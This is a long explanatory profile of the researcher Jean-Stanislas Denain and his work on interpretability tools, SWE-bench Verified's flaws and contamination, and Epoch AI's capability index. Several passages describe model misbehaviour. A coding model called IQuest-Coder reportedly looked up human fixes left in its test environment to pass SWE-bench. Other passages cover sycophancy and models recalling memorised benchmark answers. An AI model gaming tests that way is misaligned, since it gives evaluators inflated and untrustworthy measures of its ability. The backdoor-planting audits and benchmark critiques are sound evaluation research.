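# Jean-Stanislas Denain: from research on neural network internals at Berkeley to measuring AI progress at Epoch AI

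## Education and doctoral research at Berkeley

Jean-Stanislas (JS) Denain is a senior researcher at Epoch AI, a research organisation that follows trends in artificial intelligence, where he leads the Insights team. Epoch AI's *(Senior) Researcher*, an advertisement for a post under Denain, lists the team's subjects as computing hardware, the power needs of data centres, the capabilities of models, and the economic effects of their use. Much of the evidence on capabilities comes from benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks and scoring rules that researchers use to compare AI models. People outside Epoch read Denain's work because it bears on the disputed questions of how fast AI is improving and whether it has begun to speed up its own development. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, devoted a podcast episode in September 2026 to debating these questions with him.

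Denain writes on his personal page that he studied applied mathematics at École polytechnique, a French engineering school, before moving to California for a PhD in statistics at UC Berkeley, advised by Jacob Steinhardt. The page is undated and still describes him as a PhD student. His Epoch AI staff page, *Jean-Stanislas Denain*, mentions no degree, and a computer science bibliography of the same title lists papers from 2020 to 2024 but no thesis. None of these pages shows whether he completed the doctorate. Steinhardt is a Berkeley statistician who, according to MATS's *Jacob Steinhardt*, also co-founded and runs Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that builds tools for understanding AI systems.

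The three papers that Denain lists from Berkeley are about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. A neural network passes its input through a stack of layers, each of which turns one long list of numbers into another. A person can read almost nothing off these numbers, so researchers use tools such as formulas that compare two networks, pictures that highlight what a network responds to, and methods for decoding a half-finished computation. In the first two papers, Denain and his co-authors tested such tools on cases where they already knew the right answer. In the third, they mostly used a tool to study networks rather than to test the tool, and knowing the right answers let them find how deep in the network an error arose.

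### Comparing two networks from the inside

Two networks can reach the same accuracy and still work differently inside. By 2021 researchers had several formulas for measuring this difference, but they gave conflicting results, even on whether two networks end up alike when only the random numbers used to start training differ. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) sought to determine which formulas were reliable. Frances Ding, the first author, was also at Berkeley then and later studied biases in AI models of proteins. The paper appeared at NeurIPS 2021, one of the main machine learning conferences, according to ML Anthology's publication list *Steinhardt, Jacob*.

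What the formulas compare is a pair of tables. Each table has one row per neuron in a layer and one column per input, and each cell holds that neuron's response to that input. Comparing cell by cell would be pointless, because nothing makes the fifth neuron of one network correspond to the fifth neuron of another. Call the two tables A and B, after centring them and scaling them to the same overall size. The paper covers five measures of the distance between them, from three families:

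- The orthogonal Procrustes distance comes from rotating A until it lies as close to B as possible and taking what is left over: the minimum, over all rotations R, of ‖B − RA‖².
- Centered kernel alignment (CKA) starts from how similar each pair of inputs is within A, does the same within B, and compares the two patterns. In its linear form the distance is 1 − ‖ABᵀ‖² / (‖AAᵀ‖ · ‖BBᵀ‖).
- Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds directions in A and B along which the inputs line up best, and yields a correlation for each pair of directions. Three of the five measures are ways of averaging these correlations. The best of them was a weighted average, PWCCA.

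Ding and colleagues borrowed their criteria from statistical testing. A good measure should have sensitivity, registering changes that affect what a network can do, and specificity, staying small under changes that do not. They first ran a rough check of each on versions of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. For specificity, they compared pairs of BERT models that differed only in their random starting point. PWCCA failed because it gave a larger distance between the two models' seventh layers than between one model's seventh layer and any other layer of that model. For sensitivity, they deleted a layer's principal components (its main directions of variation), smallest first, and measured how well a simple classifier could still identify a sentence's sentiment from what remained. CKA failed because its distance did not rise above the level of random variation until 97%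 of the components were gone, when the classifier's accuracy had already dropped from 80% to 63% (chance is 50%). The Procrustes distance crossed the same threshold at about 85% of components and PWCCA at about 55%.

These checks rest on intuition about which changes ought to matter, so Denain and his coauthors used measured behaviour instead. They took a collection of representations, chose the one with the highest accuracy on some task as a reference, and computed how far each of the others was from it in distance and in accuracy. A good distance measure should rank the representations in roughly the same order as the accuracy differences do. The table gives the rank correlations for most of the language tests, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

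| What varied between the models | Behaviour used as the yardstick | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start and layer depth | Reading sentiment from a layer | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Random start and deleted components | Reading sentiment from a layer | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Random start of fine-tuning | Accuracy on misleading sentence pairs | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
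| Random start of all training | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| Random start of all training | Accuracy on numerical reasoning | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |

Procrustes, the oldest and least fashionable of the measures, comes first in only one row but last in none. Its average over all the language tests was 0.580, against 0.557 for CKA and 0.544 for PWCCA, and on image models it was level with CKA. In the third row, models that differed only in the random start of fine-tuning ranged from 0 to nearly 60% accuracy on the misleading sentences. Contrary to the paper's initial intuition, some of the "noise" for which it had faulted PWCCA was therefore a real difference in behaviour. Every measure did badly in the last two rows, and the paper offered those tests as a challenge for later work.

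A small calculation shows why CKA misses so much. Suppose two representations share the same main directions, with strengths 10 and 1 in the first and 10 and 3 in the second. Although the weaker direction has tripled in strength, the CKA distance is about 0.003 on a scale that runs to 1, while the Procrustes distance is about 0.037 on a scale that runs to 2. CKA uses squared strengths, so the larger direction dominates the result. CCA gives a distance of exactly zero because it ignores strengths altogether.

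The approach has lasted better than the ranking. *ReSi* (2024), a later benchmark for similarity measures, also tests the rank correlation between similarity scores and differences in accuracy. Doubts about CKA have persisted too. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) reports that CKA values have no intuitive meaning and that a variant of CKA can differ significantly from how interchangeable two networks are in use. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) still includes Procrustes, CCA and CKA among the standard tools.

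*A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) poses the biggest problem for anyone hoping to settle the matter by picking the best formula. The paper cites Ding and colleagues as evidence that the measures can disagree, but when CKA, Procrustes and a third measure were applied to the same set of models, the choice of measure affected the ordering less than expected. Settings within a single measure mattered more. In four of five configurations, switching from one convention for computing distance to another changed the verdict.

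### Faults planted on purpose

Ding and colleagues ended by calling their method a "counter-audit". If interpretability tools are used to audit a model, someone should also check the tools, for instance by building a backdoor into a network and seeing whether the tools reveal it. In *Auditing Visualizations*, Denain and Steinhardt (2022) ran this kind of check on the pictures that researchers make of image classifiers.

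They assembled 24 abnormal networks, all of one standard design (ResNet-50), and 12 normal ones that differed only in their random start. Ten of the 24 had anomalies they called stark. These networks had trained on noisy images, on images altered by an adversary, or on images with their textures replaced, which in most cases lowered ordinary accuracy. Of the other 14, whose anomalies were subtle, six contained a backdoor, a small trigger pattern that makes the network misclassify any image carrying it. Four had learned from images that sometimes or always had the number of the correct class printed in a corner. Three had never seen any image of one particular class, such as backpacks, and one had trained on photographs with blurred faces.

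Four of the five visualisation methods mark the parts of an image that most influenced the network's decision. The fifth, Caricatures, generates a new image that exaggerates what a given layer responds to. To avoid relying on anyone's eye, Denain and Steinhardt scored the pictures by computer, with a distance that tracks human judgements of visual similarity. A network's anomaly score is the average distance between its picture and those of the normal networks, divided by the average distance among the normal networks' own pictures. A method detects a faulty network if the network's score, averaged over 50 ordinary test images, exceeds that of every normal one. The paper gives the results as fractions, which work out to these counts:

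| Method | Stark (10) | Backdoor (6) | Printed class number (4) | Blurred faces (1) | Missing class (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 9 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 10 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Caricatures | 10 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The methods caught nearly all the faults that the accuracy figures would mostly have revealed anyway, but only between four and seven of the fourteen faults where they were actually needed. With other versions of the visual distance, a couple of methods detected one of the three missing-class networks, but the overall results were similar.

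In a second, easier test, Denain and Steinhardt mixed 40 normal images with 40 on which the faulty network was known to misbehave, and checked whether the methods gave the second group higher anomaly scores. They measured the probability that a random abnormal image outscores a random normal one, so guessing would give 50%. Of all the combinations of method and network, 31% exceeded 70%, and 54% fell between 40% and 60%. On backdoors, though, the four methods that mark image regions all reached at least 94%. These included Integrated Gradients, which had detected only one backdoored network in six in the earlier detection test. That test used ordinary images, which don't activate a backdoor, while the second test supplied images that already contained the trigger, and finding such images is most of an auditor's work.

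Denain and Steinhardt deliberately made both tests easy. The normal networks were very uniform, and half of the backdoors involved poisoning 30% to 50% of the training data. Failing the tests is therefore much stronger evidence about a method than passing them. The main limitation is that the tests require normal networks for comparison. Nobody has a dozen normal copies of a large new model to compare with a suspect one, and Denain and Steinhardt suggested checking against a written specification instead. They also tested only image classifiers of a single design, so their results don't necessarily apply to the tools researchers now use on language models. The idea of planting faults spread. A revised version of the paper describes a 2023 benchmark by Stephen Casper and colleagues, who followed them in using backdoor triggers to grade such methods. Casper's team found that most methods could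 roughly locate the trigger but could not beat a simple baseline.

### Wrong examples in a prompt

For the third paper, Denain turned to language models. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) studied what happens inside a model when its prompt contains false examples. Denain shared first authorship with Danny Halawi. ML Anthology lists the paper under ICLR 2024, another leading conference.

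A language model can pick up a task from a few solved examples in its prompt. Suppose the task is to sort words into plants, sports and animals, and the prompt reads "tomato, sport; tennis, animal; horse, plant; garlic, sport; beet". The correct answer is "plant", but every example is mislabelled in a consistent way, with plants always labelled as sports, so a model that follows the pattern will answer "sport". Halawi and colleagues built prompts like this from 14 text classification datasets and a toy dataset much like the example above, with up to 40 examples in each prompt. GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, was 28 percentage points less accurate with 40 wrong examples than with 40 right ones. It also gave the specific wrong label that the examples suggested about twice as often as it did with no examples.

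To see where the error arises, the authors used the logit lens, a technique that the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist published in 2020. A model normally applies a final matrix W to the state h from its last layer to score each possible next word. The logit lens applies the same matrix early, to the state after layer ℓ: scores = W · LayerNorm(h_ℓ), where LayerNorm is a routine rescaling. The result is the prediction the model would make if it stopped there. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, gives two reasons for caution. The matrix is suited to the format of the last layer, and earlier layers may organise their information quite differently. The method also shows only correlation, not what causes an output.

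In GPT-J, prompts with right and wrong examples gave similar accuracy up to about layer 13. After that, accuracy kept rising with right examples and fell with wrong ones, and the split came at almost the same depth on all but two datasets. Denain and his coauthors call this point the critical layer and the later decline "overthinking". As that decline would suggest, removing the layers after the sixteenth raised GPT-J's average accuracy on wrong-example prompts, from 37.4% to 47.7%, while lowering it by about a point and a half on right-example prompts. Removing only the attention heads in those late layers, the components that bring in information from earlier in the prompt, had almost the same effect (47.6%). Removing only the other main component barely changed accuracy (38.0%).

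The same cut helped on most datasets in all eleven models tested, but the size of the effect varied a great deal. The dramatic gains were in GPT-J. On average, the cut improved GPT2-XL by less than three points and GPT-NeoX by less than one, with standard errors of about a point and a half.

Halawi and colleagues then looked for the heads responsible. They scored each head by how much of its attention goes to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the new word, minus its attention to the other labels, scaled for the number of classes. In the prompt above, a head processing "beet" that puts 0.3 of its attention on each "sport" label and 0.05 on each of the other two labels would score 0.6 − 0.1/2 = 0.55. Using only the toy dataset, they picked the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1% of the total, and set their output to zero. Across the 14 real datasets, this reduced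 the accuracy gap between prompts with correct and incorrect examples by 38.9% on average, and lowered accuracy on prompts with correct examples by 1.3 points. Removing five random heads barely helped. Consistent with the hypothesis, the chosen heads raised the false label's score by 6.5 more than the true label's on the toy task, while random heads affected the two scores about equally.

So more than 60% of the gap remained, and the figures for single datasets are noisy. On one paraphrase dataset with random labels, removing five random heads "closed" 47% of the gap. Wording also mattered, as accuracy rose and then fell with ten of 15 phrasings of the same sentiment task but not with the other five. Halawi and colleagues add that setting a head to zero may push the model into states it never normally enters, which would make any comparison less reliable. Steinhardt and Halawi were both among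 the developers of the tuned lens, a successor to the logit lens that learns a separate translation for each layer. *Jacob Steinhardt*, a profile page at the research organisation FAR.AI, describes it as more reliable than the original. Halawi and colleagues report that it showed overthinking in further models.

Later work has found the same pattern in some cases but not others. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) examines prompts whose labels override the meaning of the words. In a small Llama model with 16 layers, the correct answer was readable almost 100% of the time at layers 9 to 11 and 0% of the time by layer 14. Transplanting internal states between runs supported this result with causal evidence, which the lens cannot provide. But the figure also fell to 49% in the upper layers in the control condition, so the misleading labels do not account for all of the drop.

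*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) looks for the same signature in sycophancy, where a model endorses a user's mistaken opinion. The signature did not appear in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, where the tracked signal was strongest at the last layer, with no peak midway and no later reversal. Sycophancy is a different behaviour from copying false examples, so this result does not refute Halawi and colleagues, but it is evidence against a late override being the usual reason models give wrong answers when they could have given right ones.

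*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) traces two further groups of heads that, along with the five, take part in handling false examples. The paper also reports that heads of this kind help with useful tasks, such as deciphering a code and adding in base 8, and warns that switching them off to make a model more truthful could damage those abilities.

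## The move to Epoch AI and the study of what benchmarks measure

Denain was already working with people from Epoch AI during his doctorate. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveyed ways to improve a model after its main training. The paper lists Denain under UC Berkeley and one of his three co-authors, Pablo Villalobos, under Epoch. About a year later, Denain co-authored the paper that introduced FrontierMath, Epoch's benchmark of advanced mathematics. The reference list of *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025) places him eighth among the FrontierMath paper's 24 authors.

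It is not clear from the public record when Denain joined Epoch's staff. The author note on an Epoch report of June 2025 still describes him as a graduate student at Berkeley. The note on *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), a December paper about putting models on one scale, gives his present role, but Epoch doesn't date these notes and may have rewritten that one later. The earliest firm date for the role is 22 September 2026, when Lambert (2026) introduced him in the same terms in *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*. By then he was publishing steadily with Epoch. The ten latest items on his Epoch staff page, nine of them written with others, run from February to July 2026 and cover subjects including robot production, biological AI models, the cost of running models and the job advertisements of AI companies.

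A test score depends on more than the model, a problem that the 2023 survey addressed and that recurs in his later work. Davidson and colleagues looked at tools such as calculators and web browsers, better prompts, extra training on better data, methods for choosing among several answers, and scaffolds, the software around a model that gives it prompts, tools and a working environment. To compare techniques that help on different tests, they expressed each improvement as an equivalent increase in training compute. If an unenhanced model would need compute C′ to match an enhanced model trained with compute C, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. Toolformer, a fairly small model that can call a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. Toolformer's gain was therefore above 20, from extra training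 that used about 0.1% as much compute as the original training.

Most of the techniques had gains above 5. However, Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and had little confidence in any single figure. Each gain also applies only to the benchmark used to estimate it. The training that turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT had a gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions but none on many other language tests. One programming scaffold had a gain above 10 but made each answer about 80 times as expensive to produce.

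### A benchmark made of old bug reports

When Epoch AI (2024) launched its Benchmarking Hub, a site for its own tests of leading models, it planned to add SWE-bench Verified, among other benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified was becoming a standard measure of programming ability among AI companies. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Denain and Florian Brand, a doctoral student at Trier University in Germany, investigated what a score on it means (Brand and Denain, 2025).

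Each task comes from a real fix to a public program on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Someone reported a problem, and the project's maintainers accepted a fix for it. A model receives the problem report and the code as it stood just before the fix, and has to write its own fix. In one task, from the web framework Django, someone reported that the login function queried the database even when no username was given. The human fix was two lines long and made the function stop immediately if the username or password was missing.

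The model is not shown the human fix or the tests used to score it. Some of these tests failed on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. Others passed on the old code and should still pass, to check that the fix hasn't broken something else. The model gets credit only if every test passes. OpenAI created the Verified version in 2024 by having three engineers check each problem in a larger set for clear wording and fair tests, then keeping 500 of them.

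Brand and Denain thought this much more realistic than earlier programming benchmarks, most of which consisted of self-contained puzzles, but they found the range of work narrow. All 500 tasks come from twelve Python projects, with nearly half from Django and over 80% from the five largest projects. Half of the reports date from 2020 or earlier. The engineers who checked the tasks estimated that someone familiar with the code would need less than 15 minutes for 39% of them, between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%, and more than four hours for only three tasks. Human fixes changed an average of five lines of code in the first group and 14 in the second.

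These time estimates may be too low. Brand and Denain cite a small trial by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, in which engineers needed 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes for four tasks that were supposed to take 15 minutes. Four tasks are weak evidence, and nobody knows how familiar the engineers were with the projects. Brand and Denain concluded that the benchmark tests whether a model can make simple, well-described repairs, and that it leaves out designing new features and handling the vague requests that take up much of an engineer's day. This conclusion doesn't depend on the time estimates, because the amount of code changed also shows that most of the tasks are small.

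Brand and Denain defended the benchmark on one point. Other researchers had complained that some of its problem reports suggest a solution, and had called this a leak. Brand and Denain replied that real bug reports often suggest solutions and that many projects ask for them.

### How many tasks are broken

Some tasks are invalid because the report is unclear or because the tests check for something the report never mentions. To estimate how many, Brand and Denain took the five best entries on the public leaderboard and found 85 tasks, or 17% of the benchmark, that none of them had solved. They examined 40 of these by hand and judged 14 (35%) invalid. If the same share holds for all 85, about 30 tasks are invalid, or 6% of the benchmark. (Elsewhere they put the number of unsolved tasks at 80, which still gives about 6%.) When they also applied this share to tasks that only one or two of the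 five entries had solved, the total rose to 10%. Their final estimate was 5% to 10%. They considered their marking strict. For example, they failed one task because its report mentioned negative hours while the tests also covered negative minutes.

The upper figure of 10% is 50 tasks, which is 35% of about 143. So the estimate allows for errors among roughly 140 hard tasks and assumes that the remaining 360 are sound. The sample was also only 40 tasks, so even if Brand and Denain picked them at random, the 6% could be anywhere from about 4% to 8% by chance alone.

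Eight months later OpenAI published a larger audit in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) and withdrew its support for the benchmark. The audit covered the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%), so at least 16% of the whole benchmark is seriously faulty.

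OpenAI's count and the review's upper estimate are based on similar numbers of hard tasks, 138 and about 140, so they differ mainly in the share judged to be broken, 59% for OpenAI and 35% for the review. The most common fault is that the tests accept only one way of writing the fix. In one task, for example, the report is a request for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints. The tests look for a new function called get_annotation, a name the report never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. Other tests cover too much. A task from a mathematics library describes one bug, but its tests check fixes for three.

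A METR study from March 2026 offers some evidence on the other side. METR asked maintainers of three of the twelve projects to judge 31 AI-written fixes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problem reports. They found a valid fix wrongly rejected for only one of the 27, though with so few cases the true rate could be nearly a fifth. The maintainers were also strict, accepting only 68% of the human fixes that their projects had adopted. OpenAI had examined whether a task's tests could reject a good fix, whereas METR's maintainers judged particular fixes, which may have been bad regardless of the quality of the tests.

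Even so, the estimate of 5% to 10% looks too low. OpenAI's audit covered more than three times as many tasks with many more reviewers, and OpenAI was criticizing a dataset it had published itself. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the benchmark's page on the hub, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" without explaining why, but still quotes the same estimate.

### Remembered answers and patches that pass

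The review's warning about contamination, the presence of a benchmark's problems or answers in a model's training data, has held up much better. Brand and Denain rated the risk as high because the code, reports and fixes are public, nobody updates the set, and AI companies train on public code. They inferred this from the data's origins and had not found a model reproducing a memorized answer.

OpenAI did find models doing this. It had GPT-5 prompt three other models about each task in different ways, for up to 15 turns, to elicit what they had memorized. Given a fragment of the Django report about the missing username, GPT-5.2 produced the human fix, including the right function and the exact condition. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a comment in another program word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a fix in detail. GPT-5 had access to the answers, so a second model checked that its prompts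 had not revealed too much.

Evidence that models remember some answers doesn't show how much this raises their scores, but OpenAI gives one clue. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible, which account for six percentage points of its score. While working on one of them, the model recalled roughly which version of Django had introduced a parameter required by the tests but not by the report. Memory is also a problem for the review's method of counting errors. A model that remembers the answer can solve a broken task, so a search limited to tasks that models fail will miss some broken ones.

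The faults and contamination together left little room for useful measurement. If all 82 faulty tasks could be solved only by remembering the answers, a model that had not memorized them could score at most 83.6%. The best published score had reached 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. OpenAI concluded that further gains would increasingly reflect exposure to the answers. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other companies to do the same.

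Brand and Denain had also warned that scores might be too high because a fix can pass the tests and still introduce a bug that no test covers. METR's study supports this. Four maintainers reviewed 296 fixes written by five models and decided whether they would accept each one into the project, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. METR counted every fix that failed the tests as a rejection. It then divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, the rate for human fixes, so a model with 34% of its fixes accepted would score 50%. On this scale, the models scored an average of 24 points lower than on the benchmark. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests.

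Some of the rejected fixes were only untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or did not solve the reported problem. The models had one attempt, while a human programmer normally gets comments and tries again, so METR does not treat the gap as a limit on what the models could do. The newest of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is from 2025, and later models may do better.

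One of the review's main conclusions therefore needs qualifying. Brand and Denain wrote that saturation, the point at which the best models all score too high to be told apart, would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium problems in Python projects on their own. A high score does show that a model can usually get the tests to pass on familiar code, but not that the maintainers would want the result or that the model could do as well on private code it has never seen.

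### The same model with different scores

The review's boldest claim was that the scaffold determines a score on SWE-bench Verified as much as the model does. Brand and Denain put the effect of a good scaffold at up to 20% and gave three examples:

| Model | Lower score | Higher score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 62.3% | 70.2%, with a custom scaffold | 7.9 points |
| GPT-4o | 23%, with SWE-Agent | 33.2%, with Agentless | 10.2 points |
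| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 33%, with Epoch's tools | 57.6%, with Agentless, as reported by DeepSeek | 24.6 points |

These effects are large, but they do not quite support the claim. Claude 3.7's worse result is still 29 points above GPT-4o's better one, so the choice of model matters far more in that comparison. The claim is more convincing for models of similar ability. The best published score rose by six points in the half-year before OpenAI's audit, which is less than any difference in the table. Epoch AI's own results also suggest that the setup matters. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, raised the limits on how much text a model could use and rebuilt the test environments, and it reports that scores improved significantly. It made all these changes at once, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the scaffold alone.

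In late 2025 Epoch AI returned to the subject in a newsletter article, *Why benchmarking is hard*. It is unconfirmed whether Denain contributed. Changing only the scaffold shifted scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open Chinese model. The two models scored between about 55% and 72% across the three scaffolds compared, according to a chart described in The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*.

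Mistakes in the test environment can also distort a score. The Decoder reports that a model called IQuest-Coder beat much larger rivals on SWE-bench because its environment still contained the project's later history, where the model looked up the human fixes. Epoch deletes that history and cuts off network access before it runs the benchmark.

Open models are also difficult to evaluate because many companies host the same model and some run it worse than others. Epoch AI tested several of these services on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four possible answers each. The model GLM-4.6 scored about 80% through some companies and below 40% through others. Some services refused requests when they were busy, and others cut answers short or allowed less text than they advertised. Epoch retried failed requests up to three times and then marked them wrong, so much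 of the spread reflects faulty service rather than the model's knowledge of science. The problems were worst for new models, and people most want a model's scores in the first days after its release. Epoch normally fixes such errors before publishing scores on its hub.

Some differences between scores need no such explanation because they could be due to chance. Epoch also ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond with various prompts and temperatures (the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is). The averages ranged from 74% to 80%, and Epoch found the differences not statistically significant. For a score of p on n questions, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.77 and n = 198, this is about 0.03, or three percentage points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 4.2 points if they are independent, so a six-point gap,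 or 12 questions, is only 1.4 standard errors. The usual threshold for significance is about two, which a six-point gap would reach on a test of nearly 400 questions.

The calculation is somewhat too cautious, because Epoch used the same 198 questions for every setting, so some of the luck in the choice of questions cancels out. But Epoch also repeated the test without changing the prompt or temperature, and the scores still varied by about as much.

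## One scale for AI capability, and whether progress has sped up

A benchmark can only distinguish between models if it is neither far too hard nor too easy for them. GPT-2 was much better than the original GPT, but both would score 0% on FrontierMath. OpenAI's o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, a common-sense test from 2019. Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks usually take one to three years to saturate, so a single test rarely stays useful long enough to show whether progress has changed speed. Even models released around the same time may not have been tested on any of the same benchmarks.

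Ho and colleagues set out to combine many short-lived tests into one long scale. Denain is the second of the paper's five authors, three of whom work at Epoch and two at Google DeepMind, which funded the research. When several models have taken both an old test and a new one, the researchers can use their scores to work out how much harder the new one is. They can then compare a model that took only the old test with one that took only the new test.

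### How the scale works

Ho and colleagues assume that one number describes each model's capability and that a benchmark score depends on how far this number lies above or below the benchmark's difficulty:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise as models improve. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a score between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

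WinoGrande has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1 on this scale, and GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60. Without adjusting for lucky guesses, GPT-4's predicted score is 1/(1 + e⁻¹·⁶), or 83%. GPT-5, with a capability of 2.65, has a predicted score of 93%. The large improvement in capability adds only ten points because the test is close to saturation. On a test with the same slope and a difficulty of 2, the two models would score 40% and 66%.

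WinoGrande's difficulty of 0 and slope of 1 were chosen rather than estimated from the data. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty would leave each difference C − D, and so every predicted score, the same. Doubling all the capabilities and difficulties while halving all the slopes would also leave the predicted scores unchanged. Infinitely many sets of numbers therefore fit the data equally well, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. Fixing one benchmark's difficulty gives the scale a zero, and fixing its slope gives it a unit.

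The data were 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings. Epoch ran some of the tests itself and collected the other results from outside sources, which did not always use the same scaffold for every model. Ho and colleagues dropped any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. They then used a standard least-squares routine to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the observed scores, 253 numbers in all. The fit did not use models' release dates or the amount of computation that went into them, so any trend over time comes from the scores themselves.

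The trend was close to a straight line. The best models gained 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. Ho and colleagues repeated the analysis 100 times with random subsets of the benchmarks and got a median of 0.54, so the rate does not depend on a few tests. They also looked for signs that companies tune their models to the tests they advertise. Capability estimates were 0.12 units higher on nine recent benchmarks for which AI companies had published scores than on ten for which they had not. That is about two and a half months of progress, but random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps that large. With so few benchmarks, the check could easily miss a modest effect.

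A model can improve because its developers use more computation to train it or because they use that computation better. To separate the two, Ho and colleagues wrote capability as C = k·log F + b, where F is the training compute, k is the benefit of adding more, and b is the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k from three families of Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, and got an average of 0.168. With that value, b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. Log F could therefore fall by 0.297/0.168, or 1.77, each year without reducing capability. Since e¹·⁷⁷ is about 6, developers needed roughly six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability.

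This figure is much less secure than the 0.55. It comes from twelve Llama models. The Llama 3.1 family alone implies a twentyfold saving, while the other two families imply a fourfold or fivefold one. Ho and colleagues could not identify the reason for the difference. Their full range runs from 1, which would mean no saving, to 50. When they estimated k from every model with known training compute, the saving fell to about threefold, though they expected that method to underestimate it.

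### What a step on the scale is worth

A capability of 2.65 means little by itself. Ho and colleagues therefore linked the scale to METR's time horizon, which measures how long the tasks that a model completes half the time would take a skilled human. They fitted the link on about 60% of the models that METR had measured and checked it on the rest:

time horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

The formula gives the time horizon in minutes, the only unit that roughly matches the paper's forecast of a 17-week horizon at a capability of about 4.4. At 4.4, it gives about 115,000, which is 11 weeks if the unit is minutes but 13 years if it is hours. For GPT-4, the exponent is 3.69 × 1.60 − 4.58 = 1.32, so the time horizon is just under four minutes. For GPT-5, the exponent is 5.20, so the horizon is 181 minutes, or about three hours. The horizon doubles with each 0.19-unit rise in capability, which takes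 about four months at the measured pace.

For the models held out for testing, the capability score explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Individual benchmarks with enough data to test explained a median of 62%. METR's tasks all involve software, however, so GPT-5's three-hour time horizon applies to programming, not to work in general.

Epoch publishes a continuously updated version of the scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The ECI rescales the numbers so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. One of the paper's units equals about 24 ECI points, so 0.55 units a year is about 13 points a year.

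Equal steps on such a scale may not be equal gains in ability. Epoch AI responds that the index is linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about may not rise linearly with the index. For example, when the index began, five more points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon, not to a fixed number of extra minutes.

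Under the formula, steps are equal in the sense that each extra point multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21, so ten points multiply the odds by e²·¹, or about eight. A model that starts at 50% would rise to 89%, and after another ten points to 98.5%. The formula doesn't guarantee that the second step is as useful as the first. This matters for claims about the speed of progress, because a straight line on this scale could curve on one with different spacing. Time horizon is a helpful check because its spacing comes from how long tasks take people.

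High scores are also weak evidence that a model can do a particular job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead the index.

Ho and colleagues accept the other main objection, that no single number can describe abilities as uneven as those of AI models. In their own results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its estimated capability predicted, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test that involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the reverse pattern. The paper also cites Greg Burnham, who analyzed nearly the same data and found a second dimension, which Burnham called "Claudiness" and described as being strong at programming but weak at vision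 and mathematics.

They argue that the single number still predicts most scores well. It accounts for an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. They chose the simplest version to see whether it would work at all, and suggested that others build versions with several dimensions.

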